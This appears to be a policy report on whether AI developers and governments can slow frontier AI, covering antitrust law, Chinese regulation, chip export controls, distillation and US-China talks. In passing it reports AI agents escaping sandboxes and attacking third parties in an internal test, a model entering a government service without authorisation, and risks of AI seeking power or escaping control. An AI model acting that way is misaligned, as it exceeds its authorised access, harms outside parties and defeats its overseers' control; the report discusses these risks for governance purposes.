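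AI companies could fairly reply that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. But that argument matters mainly at the later exemption stage. The Commission first asks whether rivals have agreed to compete less on technical progress, which a pacing agreement openly commits them to do. If the purpose of an agreement is to restrict competition, the Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect. A company that slows down with its rivals could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with up to 3% for neglecting risk assessments or breaching the AI Act's other duties on general-purpose models.

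Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed companies that made more than 90% of the washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least efficient models. It counted the benefit to society from reduced pollution as well as users' lower electricity bills. AI developers could cite this precedent and argue that avoiding a serious accident is a similar benefit, one that almost every user would share.

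The other two conditions look harder to meet. The companies would have to show that neither a shorter delay nor separate safety measures would be enough. A pacing agreement also works only if nearly every frontier developer joins it, and it would then remove most competition on the speed of progress. AI companies could still compete on price and quality, as the washing-machine makers could, but much of their competition is over the capability of their newest models. The companies would have to judge for themselves whether they qualified, and prove it if the Commission or a court disagreed, though they could ask the Commission for informal guidance first.

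### What American antitrust law prohibits

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court would first look for an agreement, and a company that pauses on its own hasn't made one, even if public pressure led it to pause. Felstead therefore sees little legal risk in such a pause. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were of this kind.

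If companies have committed themselves to one another, the court decides how to judge the agreement. It assesses most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But it treats a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well judge it illegal per se. Holland & Knight thinks safety arguments would then be unlikely to succeed.

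The safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. A company that tested this would risk years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

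The risk also depends on the design of the agreement. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developers of similar models pause too, and all resume once they have met defined safety thresholds. If the companies signed a contract with each other to do this, they would run a high risk. They would have a better defence if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

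Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make such a pause work, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement. The legally safest pledges are those like the Seoul commitments, in which each company sets its own threshold, but these don't create a common limit.

Bringing in Chinese companies would add a third set of rules. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, though it too allows exemptions in the public interest.

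### Guidance, waivers and legislation

The American National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners may research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would. The Act is better suited to a joint safety laboratory.

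The government could also publish guidance. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies announced that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that a similar statement could cover AI model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but doubts that this approach would work for agreements on the pace of development. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not prevent private plaintiffs or the states from suing. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by August 2026.

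In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern but suggested that existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who held that post under President Biden, also thinks that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption.

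The companies differ in how they describe the problem. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. He may well be right, since those talks seemed to be about safety in general rather than an agreement to slow down.

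Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow waiver that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Bloomberg's source said that Congress had folded the proposal into the annual defence bill. The waiver would make it easier for companies to warn each other of danger, but it would not permit them to agree on a joint limit, so they would still have to decide separately whether to slow down.

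Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president a way to organise an agreement. It lets him bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved by an arrangement that restricts competition less. The government used this provision during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow production would be new, and would depend on a president who has rejected the idea.

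Felstead prefers a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey such an order wouldn't be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. European competition law has a similar principle for conduct that legislation requires. The closest American bill is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power is for emergencies and wouldn't limit the normal pace of development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of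 superintelligence.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Who would benefit from a joint limit

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear a waiver would protect the companies already in front. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator because it would entrench the top three laboratories. But he also sees a weakness in the charge of regulatory capture, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and a government captured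 by companies doesn't usually punish them.

How much a limit protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose the leading company scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rival scores 160. If the rule lets each company gain 7 points a year, and both do, the rival stays 10 points behind while the rule lasts. The rule could instead set one ceiling for everybody, starting at 170 and rising by 7 points a year. A rival that kept gaining 14 points a year would then catch up in about 17 months. A shared ceiling treats newcomers better, but it requires someone to measure capability reliably. Companies at the ceiling would still save some of the money that competition now forces them to spend on training, which is one reason to be wary of letting them write the rule.

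David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the leading AI companies need no rule. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". He thinks they already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous product-liability claims.

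Sacks is right that either company could legally slow down now on its own. But he also suggests that the two should "agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement would be risky under the Sherman Act. The duopoly is also less secure than he implies if a rival can use a long pause to catch up.

His case for liability has some support. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, so courts can act without a new AI law. Strict product-liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

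The July attack shows where these incentives are weak. Sinha points out that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, not its customers. Economists call such harm an externality, and customers have little reason to pay to prevent it. Product liability also fits the case poorly, because the agents were running in an internal test and most of them used a research model that OpenAI hadn't sold to anyone. The new European rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

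Liability could still make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only after the harm occurs and only up to what the developer owns. If an accident would cost $5 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most a fifth of the damage, so they have less reason to prevent it. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says complying with an AI law should not protect a careless company from being sued. His frequent critic thezvi agrees on both points. Liability also does not protect a cautious developer from falling behind a competitor that accepts the risk of lawsuits, or a Chinese one that American courts would struggle to reach.

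## What governs Chinese laboratories now

Only the Chinese government can legally order a laboratory in China to slow down. Its AI rules deal mainly with what companies offer the public and, increasingly, with what they send abroad. None of them caps how fast a company may develop its models. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, and American export controls probably slow Chinese developers, though it is hard to say by how much.

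### Beijing's authority over its companies

Beijing can intervene in a company's affairs without a dedicated AI law. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind a $2 billion deal for Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. The authorities had also investigated whether several start-ups that had expanded overseas had broken export law. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, "whether through legal or other means". Presumably it could stop a training run too, but its published rules have other purposes.

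### Rules for public services

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which China's internet regulator and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice a public chatbot needs official approval before launch.

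The measures exclude organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and use it to develop the next one, without filing anything. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, but China's is wider in one respect, because the measures also exclude models that a company offers only to customers abroad.

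Later rules have added detail without closing the gap. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how providers should check their training data and their models' answers for unlawful or harmful content. It is formally voluntary, but providers follow it to pass the assessment. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to monitoring AI risks and to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure. Webster notes that the 2023 measures likewise call for "equal emphasis on development and security".

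### Rules on losing control of AI

Chinese officials take seriously the risk that people could lose control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the possibility that advanced AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The framework is guidance, so it creates no legal duties, and it sets no limit on how fast AI may advance.

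In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Outlook India reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first such standard in the world.

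Officials are also building a test of model safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links the test to concerns such as data leaks and false answers. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed anything like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

Broader rules may follow. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news aggregator's summary drawing on Bloomberg, describes planned standards for the whole life of an AI system, and legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms. Standards that applied during development could close the gap in the 2023 measures, and a law on computing power could one day include a cap. But the reports mention no cap and give no timetable.

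### Company commitments

Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments. Separately, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them, maintain safety teams and study the risks of frontier AI. These promises are voluntary and don't set a threshold at which development must stop.

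It is hard to tell how well companies keep them. By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead. The US testing centre CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern disclosure and misuse, so they are weak evidence of whether a laboratory would slow down if it had promised to.

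### China's new controls on exporting models

Chinese models spread mainly through published weights, and Beijing has so far allowed companies to publish them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness" and for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster sees an unresolved tension between the two. Open models have won Chinese companies users around the world and helped them attract investors and staff. They also suit a company that doesn't have enough chips to serve all its users itself.

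Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to use to organise. He thinks officials are more likely to step in if the models' hacking abilities begin to threaten Chinese interests.

By July, commerce ministry officials had spent a month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. According to Mint, the limits could extend to unreleased models.

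On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of export controls. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict the export of weights and source code for models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. "Important data" means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences.

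The licensing rules were open for comment for a month, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they export any listed technology, for example by selling or licensing it to a foreign company. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says no earlier revision of the list included this requirement, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

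The ministry says the controls will help ensure that AI "remains under human control", but they apply to transfers abroad. A company could develop a 10-trillion-parameter model for use in China without an export licence. Losing foreign customers may leave a company with less money for training, but this would at most slow development indirectly. Like the EU's compute threshold, the parameter threshold can also miss capable models. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion, so the controls could cover it only through the top-ten test.

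| Chinese instrument | Binding? | Does it touch the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | No. They can delay a public launch, but exclude research that a company doesn't offer to the public. |
| Generative AI security standard, 2025 | Formally voluntary | No. |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | No. It also promotes AI research. |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | No | No. It describes risks and safeguards. |
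| Policy on AI agents, 2026 | Official policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Only if safeguards take longer to build than the agents. |
| Export controls on AI, 2026 | Registration is; the licensing rules are a draft | Indirectly, through lost foreign business. |
| Company commitments, 2024 | No | No. |

### American control over chips

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can also require them for many chips made abroad, because those chips depend on American technology. US allies control other parts of the supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and export restrictions keep those machines out of China, as Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

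In his testimony in December 2025, Chhabra asked the government not to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made such sales possible. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. A seller must have an independent American laboratory test samples, make sure that the buyer screens remote users, and show that American customers won't have to wait. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that American customers have received. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain under the presumption of denial.

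Until November, Chinese companies could get round these limits by renting chips over the internet, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

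A rule that took effect on 19 November targets this practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. It also covers chips already installed if the operator later uses them for this purpose. Intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies are covered too, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

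The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 330 of its newer ones. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. They would need more than five months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 and more than two years to match GPT-4's. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to post-train a model, but probably not enough to pretrain a new flagship. It could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but a large training run needs its chips close together.

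The rule allows such arrangements with a licence. The bureau will judge applications case by case, and operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the bureau grants.

### How far the controls slow Chinese developers

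After four years of chip controls, Chinese laboratories are still only about half a year behind. Chips may matter less than Washington thinks, but Anthropic's explanation is that restricted chips reached China despite the controls. Its 2028 paper cites US prosecutors, who charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips. If much of the restricted hardware did reach China, the past four years don't show what tighter controls would do.

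The November rule is a better test, and early evidence suggests it will slow Chinese laboratories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Z.ai is behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters planned for November, and that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, has released a major model roughly every six months. It expects that interval to grow to at least 12 months if it loses all overseas access, because it couldn't make up the shortfall in China.

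The 12-month figure is a worst-case forecast, and licences may prevent that outcome. Doubling the interval between releases also wouldn't necessarily halve progress, since each release could contain more improvements. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe, although the rule applies there too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term.

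#### Compute as the bottleneck

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data they need and are limited only by compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, so a lead in chips leads to better methods. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and an end to distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

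Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it would benefit from such a lead. Its account of the shortage still seems broadly right, because people familiar with Moonshot and executives at Chinese laboratories describe the same problem and have no reason to help Anthropic. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive for most of the period of the controls, repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States.

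#### Whether controls speed up Chinese chips

Critics of the controls say they push China to develop its own chips faster. Anthropic replies that there is little evidence China's efforts will challenge the American and allied lead in chips, and that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. But China could stay behind and still be developing chips faster than it would have without the controls. The early start shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but not how many customers Huawei would have had if Chinese laboratories could have kept buying from Nvidia. Z.ai and DeepSeek now work with Huawei on systems for its chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs.

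Huawei's chip output is falling as a share of Nvidia's, but it may still be growing. If Nvidia's output triples while Huawei's grows by half, Huawei's drops from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's.

Both claims may be true over different periods. Chan expects the switch to domestic hardware to put Chinese AI further behind at first but make it less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the controls will be much less effective.

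### What crosses the border without a chip

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Chip controls don't stop the answers, because they are only text. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, but it says laboratories get in through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot has said Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

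At 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would contain 200 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the 15 trillion that a large pretraining run might use. That is too little to replace pretraining but plenty for post-training. Chan therefore expects that barriers to distillation would slow updates to existing models, while limits on remote computing would slow the development of new flagship models.

The barriers already seem to have some effect. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing the history of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning. One of Reuters' sources said better safeguards had contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Another said Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, so one company's defences may only shift distillation to its competitors'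 models. Chip controls could help a little, because a laboratory also needs compute to train on the answers it collects.

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets the whole model, which is more than they could get from its answers. A Chinese laboratory can build on an American open-weight model without evading any safeguards, and American developers can do the same with Kimi or GLM. If one developer slowed down and another published a stronger model, the first could catch up by downloading it, as could companies that had never agreed to slow down. A month after Beijing proposed a control on exporting model weights, the November rule formally repealed the US one, which Washington had already said it would not enforce.

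In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and in July 2026 officials were discussing procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By mid-October the United States had not listed the laboratories or imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. CTB with Zhou Zhou describes a narrower approach, in which some public bodies are barred from buying Chinese models, American companies defend themselves against distillation, and Washington supports American open-weight models. Even under a full ban, Chinese companies would mainly lose American users and could still train their next models.

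### An embargo is not an agreement

Export controls can slow Chinese developers, but they don't hold both countries to the same pace. They limit only hardware, and that limit can rise. Under the January rule, if American customers buy twice as many H200s, the cap on sales to China also doubles.

China has also promised nothing in return. If Huawei learns to make enough good chips, Chinese laboratories can speed up again without breaking any commitment, and until then Beijing has no reason to help Washington catch smugglers. A speed limit, by contrast, would need the Chinese government to enforce it against its own companies.

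Washington can change the controls by itself, as it did twice in 2026, and it has used them to bargain with China. In November 2025, under a trade truce between the two countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. When the bureau issued the remote-access rule a year later, China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

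Beijing may therefore ask the United States to loosen its chip controls in return for an agreement on pacing. If the United States agreed, it would give up its only effective means of slowing Chinese laboratories in exchange for a promise, and China would already have the chips if it later broke that promise.

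## Whether the United States and China have reason to slow down together

Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of these understandings limits how fast either country develops AI. American officials say the United States can't slow down because China won't, while Chinese state media describe American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Whether the two countries have reason to slow down together depends mainly on how each weighs the danger of losing the race against the danger of losing control of AI.

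### What the two governments have agreed

Fudan University traces official U.S.-China talks on AI to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to start a dialogue. The two governments' teams first met in May 2024. That November, the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. The statement rules out one use of AI, and the two sides did not set up any way to verify compliance.

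Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions only an agreement to hold talks. But Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

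At their Washington summit in late September, the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Apart from the name, the two passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely. Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both schedule the next exchange in or by November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

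Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, also included a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI but gave no details.

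The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told reporters that same day, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

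Neither government put the military understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Its scope is also uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first refers to "any military decisions" and then to the much narrower "major military actions". Even a clear rule might achieve little if the human merely approves what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

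### What the incident channel leaves open

To use the incident channel, a government would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that the White House had not said what would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that it was still undecided what would count, who would staff the channel, and what either side should do after an alert.

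Two experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, the consultant, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, because the damage was slight. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Neither threshold clearly covers that incident, because it happened in a third country.

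A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn the other country. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to assess the reports.

The lack of agreed procedures could be dangerous in a crisis. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a prompt call from Washington might calm Chinese officials, but only if they believed it and knew what the Americans would do next. The channel is therefore worth having, even though an alert doesn't oblige anyone to stop a training run.

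Bessent has similarly described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

### "China will not slow down, so we cannot"

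Bessent's remark in September that the United States can't pause because China won't is the usual argument against an American slowdown. It has three premises:

1. China will develop AI as fast as it can, whatever the United States does.
2. If the United States slows down alone, China will overtake it.
3. Being overtaken is worse than the extra risk of going at full speed.

#### Whether China would refuse

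There is good evidence that China is racing now. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The Chinese government has not offered to slow down, and its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering.

But China's behavior while the United States is also racing doesn't show what it would do if the United States offered to slow down too, which is what the premise is about. Washington has made no such offer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the September summit that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and a Chinese official could quote him to make the same argument about the United States.

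A post by the state broadcaster CCTV from around the beginning of September, which the Center for American Progress quotes at length, comes closest to setting out Chinese terms. It says that the two sides must first separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". It also says that the United States must show that any rules work on its own companies, by investigating them, publishing how it identifies dangerous models, and letting third parties audit them. The post raises the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. A broadcaster's post doesn't commit the government, but many observers took it as a signal of what Beijing wanted from the September talks.

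The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition. Washington had delayed or restricted several American models over the summer, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. This assessment seems generous, because the federal framework for restricting models was still secret, although CCTV had asked for public rules, and the restrictions covered release, not development. Still, Washington exempted Chinese open-weight models from the framework and so restricted its own companies more than China's.

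Xi's statements leave some room for an agreement. He said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's phrase doesn't contradict this, since he didn't say that keeping control requires slowing down. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that "loss of control" has many definitions in China.

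The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to cooperate, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank believes that the party worries mostly about American companies rushing out a model under competitive pressure, and that the party thinks its own companies are under control. If so, Beijing has a clear reason to want the United States to slow down, but a weaker one to slow down itself. It might still accept a limit on Chinese companies in exchange for one on American companies.

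Chinese suspicion of American motives makes a joint slowdown harder. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Someone who believes this will see an American proposal to slow down as a sign that China should speed up.

The first premise is therefore plausible but untested. An American offer that China could verify would test it, and so would a Chinese one.

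#### Whether China would overtake

The second premise depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If the United States leads by L months and slows to a fraction f of its earlier pace while China keeps going at full speed, the lead lasts L / (1 − f) months. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, so the United States could halt for seven months or go at half speed for 14 before China caught up.

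Trump says the United States leads China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, the United States could go at half speed for two to three years before China caught up. The larger the lead, the weaker the claim that the United States must not slow down at all. China might also slow down because it would have less American work to copy, as the AI Futures Project expects.

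These calculations assume that China progresses at a steady rate. If AI came to do most of the AI research at Chinese laboratories while American ones were holding back, the Chinese laboratories could pull ahead faster than calculated. A slowdown that starts early, while people still do much of the research, carries less of that risk, but it uses up some of the American lead before the most dangerous stage.

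#### Whether losing the race is the worse danger

Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" treats the outcome as a contest between two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out a third possibility, that a superintelligence escapes human control and dominates both. Which country built it would then matter much less.

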